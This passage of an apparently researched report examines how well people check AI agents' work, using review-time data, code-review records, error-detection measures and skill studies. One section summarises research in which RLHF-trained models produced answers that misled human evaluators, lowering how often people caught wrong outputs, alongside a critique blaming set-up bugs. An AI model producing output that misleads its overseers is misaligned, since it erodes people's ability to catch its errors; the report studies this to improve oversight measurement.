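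Estimating the time before the agent starts avoids this. In the same trial, developers forecast how long each task would take without AI. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between these forecasts and the actual times when developers worked without it. The forecasts are too rough for judging one task but probably good enough for averages over hundreds. They could still drift if engineers forget how long things take by hand, so a team should occasionally have someone do a task without AI.

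Tokens, the units of text for which AI providers charge, would be easier to count than time because they already appear on the bill, but they are a poor measure of the amount of work. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compared token use with code changes for 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. Among weeks with similar numbers of changes, those at the 90th percentile of token use consumed 39 to 240 times as many tokens as those at the 10th. A token-based ratio of checking to generating would largely reflect how different people like to work with agents.

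### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour as of mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, added up across all agents. This ratio limits how much attention people can give to each hour of agent activity. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked.

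If researchers had done nothing but supervise agents, they could have spent about 19 minutes on each hour of agent work. If they had supervised for a fifth of their day, they would have had just under four minutes. Before June, the upper limit was more than an hour. It has probably since fallen below 19 minutes. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on OpenAI's November update, gives a figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5. That would leave at most 10.5 minutes for each hour of agent work. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen.

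These limits apply to the attention available, but the work may also need less attention than before. An agent that watches a training run overnight adds many hours of running time but may leave only a short log to read. Agents that duplicate each other's work or get stuck also add running time without producing more to check. A faster model, however, does more work in each agent-hour. The 3.1 figure therefore measures machine time, and converting it into human-equivalent time requires knowing what the agents did.

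Some of that work still needs people. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report involved at least one human intervention. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. The agent-workday figures show that human attention has become scarcer relative to agent activity at one company. They would be evidence about the verification gap only if OpenAI also published how much of the output its researchers checked.

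### Tracking time automatically

Chan and colleagues propose software that would measure how much time researchers spend checking AI output. An AI system would monitor researchers' screens and sort their activity into categories. These would cover ordinary research, such as writing code and reading papers, and work with AI, with separate categories for prompting it, reviewing its output and debugging its behaviour. Companies would report the mean and median share of time in each category and track the shares over the years. This would automate the labelling that METR's staff did by hand, and it would separate reviewing from prompting, which METR's transcript analysis could not do.

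A screen tracker doesn't measure how hard someone is thinking. A researcher might spend fewer minutes on review but more effort per minute, or work out what is wrong with an experiment while walking home. The shares of time can also change because a company's priorities change. A falling share of time on review is ambiguous unless we also know the coverage and the volume of work, for the reasons given earlier.

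The main drawback is the risk to privacy. Software that records enough to distinguish reviewing from writing may also record private messages, medical appointments and complaints about a manager. Chan and colleagues expect employees to have concerns, and note that a detailed breakdown could also reveal a company's research strategy. Classifying activity on each person's own computer and keeping only daily totals would reduce the risk. Tracking a random sample of days might be enough to measure a trend. Managers should not see individual totals, to protect employees and to avoid giving them a reason to inflate their review time.

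### Asking people

Surveys cost less to run and supply most of the available figures on checking, but the METR trial gives a strong reason to distrust them. Its participants misjudged whether AI lengthened or shortened their total working time, even though they had reported the hours for each task themselves. They would probably find it even harder to recall how much of that time they spent checking.

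Many of the best-known surveys also come from companies with a commercial interest in the answer. Sonar, whose survey found widespread distrust of AI code, sells tools for checking it. A company that sells coding agents would benefit from the opposite finding. These interests can influence which questions a company asks and which results it publishes, even if the answers are accurate. Customers who respond to a vendor's survey may differ from other developers.

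A constant bias would matter less for a trend, provided the same people answered the same questions each time. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers in two waves and asked whether AI had changed the time they spent on six kinds of task. By the second wave, 82% said they spent less time writing code. The average answer indicated less time on every task except reviewing. Answers for testing and reviewing moved towards more time between the waves, but neither change was statistically significant.

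Individual comments suggest that some developers were checking less and others more, which the average doesn't show. One developer had done much more fact-checking six months earlier, while another now spent more time asking whether code was correct, maintainable and secure. If so, the amount of unread work could grow while the average stays flat, so a survey should report the spread of answers and ask how much AI output people accepted without reading.

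Questions about one recent piece of work would be easier to answer than those about a typical week. A company could ask reviewers, just after they approve a pull request, how long they spent on it and which parts they did not read. With the reviewers' consent, it could then check a small sample of the answers against screen recordings. If reviewers overestimate their checking time by a third in one year and by half in the next, the company can correct for the change before comparing model generations.

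## What do code-review records show?

Software has the best records of human checking because teams kept them long before AI wrote any code. A lawyer who corrects an AI-drafted contract usually leaves only a marked-up copy. When the saved-basket feature arrives as a pull request, the hosting service stores who opened it, how many lines it changes, who reviewed it, their comments on specific lines, whether they asked for changes, and when each step happened. The same fields exist for 2021 and 2026, so researchers can compare reviews from before and after agents arrived.

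The records do not include reading time, so researchers mostly use elapsed time and the number of comments instead, which currently seem to show conflicting trends. At companies, reviews now take longer and include more comments. In open-source AI projects, reviewers write far fewer comments per line than they did in early 2024.

### Longer reviews at companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied companies that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks the activity of engineering teams. Jellyfish's records combine pull requests with task lists, calendars and staff data, and show when each company began to use AI coding tools. The paper separates assistants, which suggest code while a person works, from agents.

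Chen and Stratton estimate the effect of agents by comparing companies that adopted them at different times, because companies that use agents differ in many ways from those that don't. Suppose company A adopts agents in March and company B in October. Between those months, the average review lengthens from 40 hours to 60 at A, and from 40 to 45 at B. B's increase is used to estimate how much A's reviews would have lengthened without agents, so the estimated effect of agents is the remaining 15 hours. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, pools many such comparisons. It assumes that review times at A and B would have changed by similar amounts without agents. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilots take longer at some companies than at others, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast those companies are growing.

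The estimates have changed as the data grew. October press reports, such as Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), used records from 718 firms up to March 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the results of the November version, which adds five months of data and covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

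| Effect of adopting agents | Data to March 2026 | Data to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to merge (March) or approval (August) | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished tasks | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline significant |

*AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) reports that the 49% rise was from about 7 days to 10.5. In the same data, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled.

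Finished tasks are issues in Jira, a task tracker, which count as resolved once the code is live. The earlier data ruled out an increase of more than 12% in finished tasks, and the new estimate is 13.7%. So agents may be raising output, though by much less than they raise the amount of code. Counting tasks would understate the gains if tasks had grown larger, but they don't seem to have, because the predicted time to complete a task did not change in the earlier data.

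The companies also moved people into reviewing. The November version estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. Lines of code rose by 44%, so reviewing effort per line seems to have stayed roughly the same. The companies may find this hard to sustain, because people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, and a company can't quickly hire people who know its code.

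By the end of the earlier data, 95% of the firms had adopted agents, so few firms without agents remained for comparison. As Woodruff notes, firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed described a company that, after outages, began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code. Such a rule lengthens reviews even when the code is easy to check.

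The study provides little direct evidence about model generations, because it compares companies before and after adoption and the models changed throughout. Its successive versions hint at a trend. When the first results came out, covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, Jellyfish reported that its customers' pull requests were moving through the pipeline faster. The later versions estimate that agents lengthen the process by about half. More capable agents might explain the reversal, but the companies studied and the measures also changed.

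### Fewer comments in open-source AI projects

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analysed public projects from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. (The paper's main proposal is that auditors test whether developers understand their own work.) They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter has between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests. Older pull requests have had longer to collect comments, so the analysis counts only reviews and comments from the first eight weeks after submission.

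The review rate is the share of merged pull requests that a human other than the author formally reviewed. It barely changed for ordinary contributors. For pull requests without detected AI use, it stayed at its early 2024 level of about 80%. For those with detected AI use, it was typically 8 percentage points lower, but that difference disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific people probably account for it.

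The comment rate is the number of line-specific comments that human reviewers left per thousand lines changed in the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, it had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with detected AI use and to 46% for the others.

The fall in the second group is hard to interpret. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period, but this is a minimum, because engineers can use AI without leaving a trace. Much of the apparently human code may therefore also come from AI. Alternatively, busy reviewers may be commenting less on everything.

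Regular contributors with signs of AI use also submitted about three times as much code in spring 2026 as in early 2024 (a median increase of 202%). Three times the code at 36% of the earlier comment rate gives about 1.1 times as many comments. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of pull requests, but it suggests that reviewers write about as many comments as before, on three times as much code.

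Bodkin and colleagues separately analyze 42 accounts that each had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter. They call these accounts "fleet operators" because the accounts use automation to submit changes in bulk. Humans reviewed about half of the fleet operators' pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% at the recent low point. In projects that were active throughout, the rate fell only to about 40%, so at least half of the drop came from changes in the mix of projects. Only 3% to 7% of fleet operators' pull requests received any comment on a specific line, compared with 20% to 26% for everyone else.

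Some bulk changes, such as replacing the same outdated function name in hundreds of places, need little discussion. The accounts are also selected by volume, whether or not they use AI. Their low review rate therefore shows where human review is rarest, but not how carefully people review AI code.

The analysis's main weakness as a trend line is that it skips the 18 months between the baseline and October 2025, so comments may have started to decline before coding agents became common. Three recent quarters are also too few to connect with particular model releases.

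### From lines of code to releases

A third study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), compares generations of coding tools directly. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and, according to Quartz (2026), combined public records with internal data from Microsoft. IT Brew reports that agents that work alongside a developer in real time raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20%. The gains from older autocomplete tools were also smaller for releases than for code written. Infobae's *Por qué la IA acelera tu trabajo pero no tu empresa* (2026) gives different figures for more than 500,000 developers and all kinds of AI tool together, with 240% more weekly code changes and 30% more releases.

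Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that AI can replace little of the human part of the work. In the formula that economists commonly use for this, with equal weights for illustration, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the AI's contribution, H is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, as 1 − 1/0.25. Doubling A raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by eight raises output by 26%. If human effort stays fixed, no further increase in A can take the gain much beyond 26%.

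Reviewing is part of that human effort, but comparing 741% with 20% exaggerates its role. Most of the drop happens between lines of code and pull requests, before any reviewer has seen the work. Review can explain only part of the later drop, from 65% more pull requests to 20% more releases, because testing and release planning also happen at that stage. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four marketplaces but no increase in total use, which slow reviews can't easily explain.

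### Congestion and attention

Longer reviews suggest congestion, where more work arrives than reviewers can promptly handle. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes how faster coding can move the bottleneck from generating code to verifying it, so that review queues lengthen. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from submission to approval is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

where λ is the number of pull requests that arrive each week and μ is the number that reviewers can complete. If they can complete 50 and 40 arrive, T is a tenth of a week, or four working hours. If 44 arrive, T is 6.7 hours. A 10% rise in arrivals has lengthened the process by two thirds, although each review takes as much work as before. Real teams can add reviewers or put urgent changes first, but the same effect helps explain why elapsed time can grow so much faster than the work itself.

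A queue of this kind lengthens only the wait for a reviewer. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, that wait grew by 59.9%, but the time from the start of the review to approval also grew, by 58.5%. Extra rounds of correction probably contributed to the second increase, since reviewers sent back many more pull requests. But the author and the reviewer also wait for each other between rounds, so busy schedules may have lengthened this phase too.

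LinearB, a company that sells tools for managing software teams, has data on 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organisations. ETN, a Finnish technology site, reports that those written by agents waited more than five times as long for review as the rest. A general shortage of reviewers would delay everyone's pull requests, so a difference this large within the same organisations suggests that people leave the agents' work until last. One explanation in the report is that nobody clearly owns that work. In the best-performing organisations, 79% of agents' pull requests were merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. In weaker organisations, the figure for agents was only 37%. Some of the waiting work may not be worth reviewing.

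Fewer review comments per line of code suggest that reviewers are paying less attention. Bodkin and colleagues cite earlier research in which participation in code review predicted how many defects appeared after release. They also caution that a falling comment rate doesn't prove poor understanding, and that a stable rate isn't evidence of good understanding. A reviewer may read the code carefully and have nothing to add.

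The two readings have different consequences for customers. If the saved-basket feature waits in the review queue, they get it late. If a colleague approves it after a cursory review, they may get it on time but with the flaw that shows them someone else's basket.

Chen and Stratton's figures allow a rough comparison with the open-source projects. The companies had 35.7% more pull requests and 38.6% more comments on each, so total comments rose by about 88%. Lines of code rose by 44%, so comments per line rose by about 31%. AI reviewers wrote 23% of the comments in the earlier data. If the companies' total includes AI comments in about that proportion, human comments per line hardly changed.

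| | Companies using Jellyfish | Open-source contributors using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of code | +44% | +202% |
| Comments per line | about +31% | −64% |
| Total comments | about +88% | about +9% |

Differences in review capacity probably explain much of the contrast between the companies and the open-source projects. The companies moved staff into review, and their code grew by less than 50%. The open-source projects' code grew far more, while the number of comments hardly rose.

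Both patterns can occur at the same company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that had committed to doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. AI-written changes spent about 20% longer in human review, and the company moved some of the reviewing to automated tools.

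### Other explanations

Larger pull requests would take longer to review even if nothing else had changed. Size can't explain much at the Jellyfish companies, where the average pull request grew by only about 6% (44% more lines in 35.7% more pull requests). *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites much larger increases in 2025 data from Faros AI, another vendor, on more than 10,000 developers. In teams that used AI heavily, the average pull request grew by 154% and review time by 91%, so review time per line fell by about a quarter. These data can look like congestion when review time is measured per pull request, or like less attentive review when it is measured per line.

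Larger changes could also explain much of the fall in comments per line. If a reviewer leaves four comments on a 200-line change and four on a 500-line change, the rate drops from 20 per thousand lines to 8, or 40% of its old level, which is close to the fall in the open-source projects. Whether the lower rate means less careful review depends on what the extra lines contain. A reviewer can reasonably skim 300 lines of generated test data, but not 300 lines that decide which customer sees which basket. Counting tests and generated files separately would help settle this.

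Reviewers might also comment less because the code is cleaner. In the Jellyfish records, company reviewers asked for changes more often, which is evidence against this explanation for companies. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which could mean that reviewers catch the additional faults or that many faults have yet to surface. Cleaner code could still explain the fall in comments on the open-source projects, but to explain all of it, the code would need to have less than half as much worth commenting on per line.

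Some of the missing comments have probably moved elsewhere. Bodkin and colleagues count only human comments, and Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that AI now takes part in more than one in five reviews on GitHub. If an AI reviewer points out an unused variable, a person no longer needs to. In the developer survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of respondents used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. A reviewer who asks a chatbot what a function does may never ask the code's author in a comment. An engineer may also correct an agent several times before opening the pull request, and none of those corrections appear in its record. A falling comment count can therefore overstate the loss of attention. But the survey's results did not support the idea that using AI for review removes the difficulty of keeping up with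 review volume.

Releases may lag behind code for reasons unrelated to review. Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing code, argues that review is not the bottleneck at most companies, because 92% of teams release changes in batches. Reviewed changes pile up waiting for a manual test or a change-approval meeting, so faster reviews would not get them to customers sooner. This is a good reason to be careful with the release counts in the study by Demirer and colleagues, since a project that publishes a new version every month will publish twelve a year, however much code each one contains.

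Batching is a weaker objection to Chen and Stratton's results because it happens after approval. It may delay the closing of tasks, but it can't directly lengthen the time it takes to approve a pull request. A company can test the batching argument on its own records by counting the changes that have passed review but not yet reached customers. If that number is large and growing, faster review would mostly increase it.

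## How often do people catch the errors in successive models' work?

Code-review records show how long reviewers took and what they wrote, but not which errors they missed. Measuring that requires knowing which errors the code contained.

The detection rate is the share of those errors that reviewers find. The escape rate is the number of errors per output that get past review. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject. To keep the arithmetic simple, the examples here count each flawed output as one error.

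Researchers can't calculate the detection rate from an ordinary review record, because it contains only the errors that reviewers found. If reviewers check 100 pull requests and send back 16 flawed ones, their detection rate is 80% if 20 of the 100 were flawed, but 40% if 40 were.

A detection rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Psychologists combine the two into a measure of how well someone tells good from bad:

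d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Say the shop's reviewers catch 80% of errors and wrongly reject 20% of correct work in one year, then catch 60% and wrongly reject 8% in the next. d′ is about 1.7 both times. The reviewers can distinguish good code from bad as well as before, but they approve it more readily. Stricter rules could restore the old detection rate at the price of more false alarms. If d′ itself had fallen, the reviewers would need more time, better tools or more training.

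### When the measures disagree

Reviewers may catch a smaller share of a better model's errors and still miss fewer errors overall. For example, if Model A produces 20 flawed outputs in 100 and reviewers catch 80% of them, they miss 4. If Model B produces 5 in 100 and reviewers catch half, they miss an average of 2.5.

| | Model A | Model B | Model B at ten times the volume | Question it answers |
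|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 50 of 1,000 | How reliable is the model? |
| Detection rate | 80% | 50% | 50% | How well do reviewers find the errors in front of them? |
| Escape rate per 100 outputs | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | How far can a user trust work that passed review? |
| Total errors that escape | 4 | 2.5 | 25 | How many faults will the company have to deal with later? |

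The total is the product of three quantities:

E = V × f × (1 − D)

where V is the number of outputs, f the share that are flawed and D the detection rate. Model B lets fewer errors through than model A did only while its volume is less than 1.6 times A's. At ten times the volume, reviewers would have to catch 92% of its errors to keep the total at 4.

The detection rate can fall even if no error becomes harder to find. For example, 15 of model A's 20 errors might be obvious, such as a page that crashes when it opens, and reviewers catch 90% of those. The other 5 are subtle, and reviewers catch half of them. Overall, they catch 16 of 20, or 80%. If model B makes only the 5 subtle errors, the detection rate drops to 50%, although reviewers find subtle errors as often as before. As with the mix of tasks in the verification ratio, the rate should be reported separately for each kind of error.

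Escaped errors also differ in how much harm they do. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, cites Sonar's comparison of two successive Claude models on Java assignments. Claude Sonnet 4 had a 6.3% higher pass rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the severity of its bugs was 93% higher. Both models are long out of date, but a plain count of errors would miss a change like this because it gives a misplaced button the same weight as a leaked basket.

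### Where known errors come from

The most direct method is to plant errors in correct code and give it to reviewers who don't know where they are. For example, a researcher might delete the line that checks whose shopping basket the code is loading. The researcher then knows exactly how many errors there are, and can plant the same one in code from every model. But people plant the errors they can think of, which may not resemble the ones a new model makes. They also have to make sure the planted errors never reach customers.

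Using natural errors on tasks with a known right answer avoids the first problem, because the errors are the model's own. Researchers give a model tasks that have an answer key or a thorough set of hidden tests, then show people the outputs, including the ones that failed. This works only for tasks with checkable answers, where the verification gap is probably smallest, and newer models fail fewer of these tasks each year.

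Errors that surface later can come from any kind of real work. They give a minimum for the escape rate and a maximum for the detection rate, because more errors may still turn up. If reviewers caught 30 errors and customers later reported another 10, the reviewers caught at most 75% of the errors.

The share of errors people catch also depends on how common the errors are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average, and they missed a smaller share when such cells were more common. The students had no AI output to check, and reading code is a different skill. If the effect carries over to reviewing AI output, reviewers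 would catch a smaller share of model B's errors than of model A's because B makes fewer. A test in which half the outputs contain errors would also overstate the share of errors people catch in ordinary work.

Adding reviewers may not help. When one image in ten was cancerous, a majority vote among seven students did worse than the average student, because most students were wrong about most of the cancerous cells. A rule that lets any one reviewer block a change would avoid this but would produce more false alarms.

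Planting errors could itself make reviewers more alert. In a field experiment on a platform for labelling medical images, Epping and colleagues raised the share of cancerous cells from 20% to 50% in the test images that came with feedback, while keeping it at 20% in the ordinary work. People then missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary work. A software company might welcome that effect, but it should keep the number of planted errors constant from year to year so that a change in the test isn't mistaken for a change in the models.

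### Experiments with human reviewers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that people caught far fewer errors in the work of small, now obsolete models after the models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, usually by using a program that imitates human ratings.

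In a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw the model's answer and its argument before deciding. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

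| Task | Wrong outputs that evaluators did not accept, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward specific to the task | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, general reward | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The models got hardly any better at the tasks. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that both versions got wrong, so the trained model did not look worse just because it now got the easy questions right. Less effort by the students can't explain the drop in programming either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Those programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the students wrote.

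Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that bugs in the training set-up probably caused much of this. According to their full post on ICLR Blogposts, the software cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward program never saw the passages, so it could reward persuasive arguments but not correct answers. When they fixed these faults in one of the reading set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead.

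The critique weakens the claim that ordinary training makes errors harder to catch, but it casts less doubt on the measurements of how often people catch them. Detection rates fell by about 20 points while the questions and time limits stayed the same, so a change in the model's output alone can have a large effect. This doesn't establish whether anything similar happens between one commercial model and the next.

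More recent research shows that people can feel sure of work they have checked badly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 participants complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that failed the automatic checks, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, typically because they ran generic checks that could not expose the fault. An engineer who tests the saved basket by logging in as a single customer makes the same mistake, since the page will look fine however many times they reload it, and a time log would still count those tests as checking.

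Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some said they checked less once a system had done well several times, and several did not notice they had been careless until something visibly went wrong. Better models make fewer visible mistakes, so people may get fewer reminders to check closely. The experiment did not test this, because it did not compare model generations.

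A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much of its work people need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Two models with the same capability score could therefore have quite different verification gaps.

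No published study appears to have measured how many errors the same people catch in the work of successive model generations. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) made a similar comparison with AI systems as the judges. It tested several generations of models as detectors on texts written by several generations of models, and found texts from the newest models the hardest to detect. But the detectors had to decide whether a person or a machine had written each text, so the result is weak evidence about whether people can find errors in such texts.

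### A panel across model generations

A large company or a research institute could afford such a panel. It could compare three models released about a year apart on 400 programming tasks, each with hidden tests that experts have checked by hand. Reviewers would see a flawed attempt from one of the models on 80 of the tasks, chosen because all three models sometimes fail them, and a correct attempt on the other 320.

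Fifty engineers would each review 40 outputs from every model, and no engineer would see the same task twice. Each output would have five reviewers, which gives 400 judgements of flawed work per model. If the true detection rate fell from 60% to 50%, a panel of that size would detect the fall about four times in five. This estimate assumes independent judgements, but in practice the five reviewers will tend to miss the same subtle errors, so adding more flawed outputs would help more than adding reviewers. At 15 minutes per review, the panel would take 1,500 hours.

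Fixing the share of flawed outputs at 20% for every model prevents differences in error rates from affecting the comparison, but it makes the panel less realistic for a model that fails only 5% of the time. To collect 80 flawed outputs from such a model at its natural rate, the engineers would have to review 1,600 outputs five times each, which would take 2,000 hours for that model alone.

To keep the engineers from knowing which model wrote the code, the researchers would remove model names and run all the code through the same formatting tool. Models also have recognisable ways of describing their work, so half the engineers could see the agent's summary with the code and half only the code. Comparing the two groups would show whether the summaries help people find errors or wrongly reassure them. At the end, each engineer would guess which model wrote each piece of code. If they guessed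 better than chance, the blinding would have partly failed.

An error should count as caught only if the reviewer describes it, because a reviewer who rejects a flawed program for the wrong reason hasn't found the flaw. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, some participants saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

### Errors found after release

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked problems introduced by 302,579 AI-written commits (saved sets of code changes) in 6,299 public software projects. They identified the commits from labels that five AI coding tools leave in a project's history, and ran automatic code checkers on the files before and after each commit. They then checked whether the problems remained in the project's latest version. Depending on the tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the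 problems they tracked were still in the latest version.

Most of the problems were minor. Code smells, which are untidy code that works but is harder to maintain, made up 89.3%. Another 6.0% could make a program fail, and these came from 1,650 commits, or about one in 180. Liu and his co-authors inspected a sample by hand and judged about 86% of the reported problems in it to be real.

The 22.7% is not an escape rate, because the commit data don't show whether anyone reviewed a change, and a problem can disappear because someone deleted the whole file. The checkers also flag only patterns that a program can recognise, so they would probably miss a basket that loads for the wrong customer, and the figure may partly reflect which teams run such programs.

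Projects seem to fix most of the problems early or not at all. Of the problems more than nine months old, 22.8% survived, compared with 21.3% of those under three months old, although the older ones had far more time to be found. Differences between earlier and later projects could also explain the similar rates. One mishandled error in ArchiveBox, a web-archiving program, lasted hours. In Firecrawl, a tool for extracting web pages, a reference to a variable that didn't exist lasted 42 days, although it would crash the program whenever that code ran.

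The number of surviving problems rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. AI-written commits multiplied over the same period, so the rise reflects volume more than the quality of any model's code or of anyone's reviewing. Liu and colleagues group all versions of a tool together and include no human-written commits, so their data can't show whether newer models leave more lasting problems than older ones, or more than people do.

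Companies could collect better data than outsiders can. With the defect records that Chan and colleagues propose, a company could compare how often outputs have defects at different levels of human review, and with different amounts of AI help in the review. The records would cover analyses of experiments and logs of training runs as well as pull requests. If defects become more common at the same level of review, the work probably needs more oversight than it used to.

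The comparison between levels of review is easy to misread because engineers choose which code to read closely. At the shop, 4% of closely read pull requests might turn out to have defects, compared with 2% of skimmed ones. This difference could arise because engineers read payment code closely, since it is complicated and mistakes in it are expensive. The shop could avoid this problem by choosing some pull requests at random for close reading and comparing their later defects with those of the rest.

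Chan and colleagues expect this to take more effort than any of the other oversight measures they recommend to companies. People can usually agree that a program has a bug, but they may argue for years over whether an analysis contains an error. Bodkin and colleagues object that the results arrive late and that no threshold is set at which a company must act. Both objections are fair, but they matter more for deciding when to stop a project than for measuring a trend.

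### Reviewers change too

A falling detection rate could also mean that reviewers have become worse at finding errors. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar Python library. Half of them could ask an AI assistant for help with two short tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on debugging, reading code and the library's concepts, without using AI.

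The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions, the part of the quiz closest to reviewing code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned that breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. They attribute the gap to programmers without AI running into more errors and learning by fixing them.

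Quiz scores seemed to depend on how participants used the assistant. The seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, while the four who had it write all the code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the gap may exist because more curious programmers chose to ask conceptual questions.

The experiment lasted about an hour and used GPT-4o in a chat window. It shows that people learned less about something new, not that experienced reviewers lost skills they already had. Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be larger with agents, which require less thought from the user. In studies that test people without AI, some participants may also use it despite the rules. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work unaided did this, and the researchers later used screen recordings to rule it out.

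*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and their earlier scores with AI overstated how well they would do alone. The researchers varied the cost of asking for help, but participants still chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. A manager who judges reviewers by work they did with AI could likewise overestimate how well they would review without it.

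In the survey behind *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of developers named skill degradation as a problem, but the same share reported significant learning benefits from AI. The paper notes that such answers don't establish any measurable change in ability. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out why better evidence is scarce. Controlled experiments can measure whether people are learning, but only in small groups, while usage data covers huge numbers of people but doesn't show what they have learned.

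Some people may also have stopped reading the code, which would lower the detection rate however skilled they are. This suggestion rests on remarks by two OpenAI researchers, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues. One barely looks at raw code any more, and the other thinks people were still reading it one or one and a half model generations ago.

A company can separate changes in its reviewers from changes in its models by keeping a stock of old outputs with known errors. Each year, the reviewers would check some they haven't seen, alongside work from the newest model. If they find 70% of the errors in the 2025 code one year and 55% the next, the reviewers or their habits have changed, because the code is the same. The company should report the results of newly hired reviewers separately, since hiring many people in one year could lower the average even if everyone who stayed was as good as before.

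## How many decisions does a delegated task leave to the model?

The most direct way to measure the intent gap is to count unspecified decisions, which are choices the agent made that neither the instructions nor the surrounding material settled. Error counts don't capture this gap. For a small task, a person can count the unspecified decisions by hand.

To count the decisions, someone lists the choices visible in the finished result and marks each one as stated in the instructions, settled by context (such as the existing code), or open. The user then says which of the open choices they would have made differently.

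A choice belongs on the list only if there was a real alternative. Wu (2026) gives a usable test in *AssumptionMiner*. The paper calls an assumption implicit if the prompt doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it holds, and another option would also satisfy the prompt but change the program's behaviour on at least one input. Wu compares the code only with the prompt, so some of these assumptions would count in this report as settled by context.

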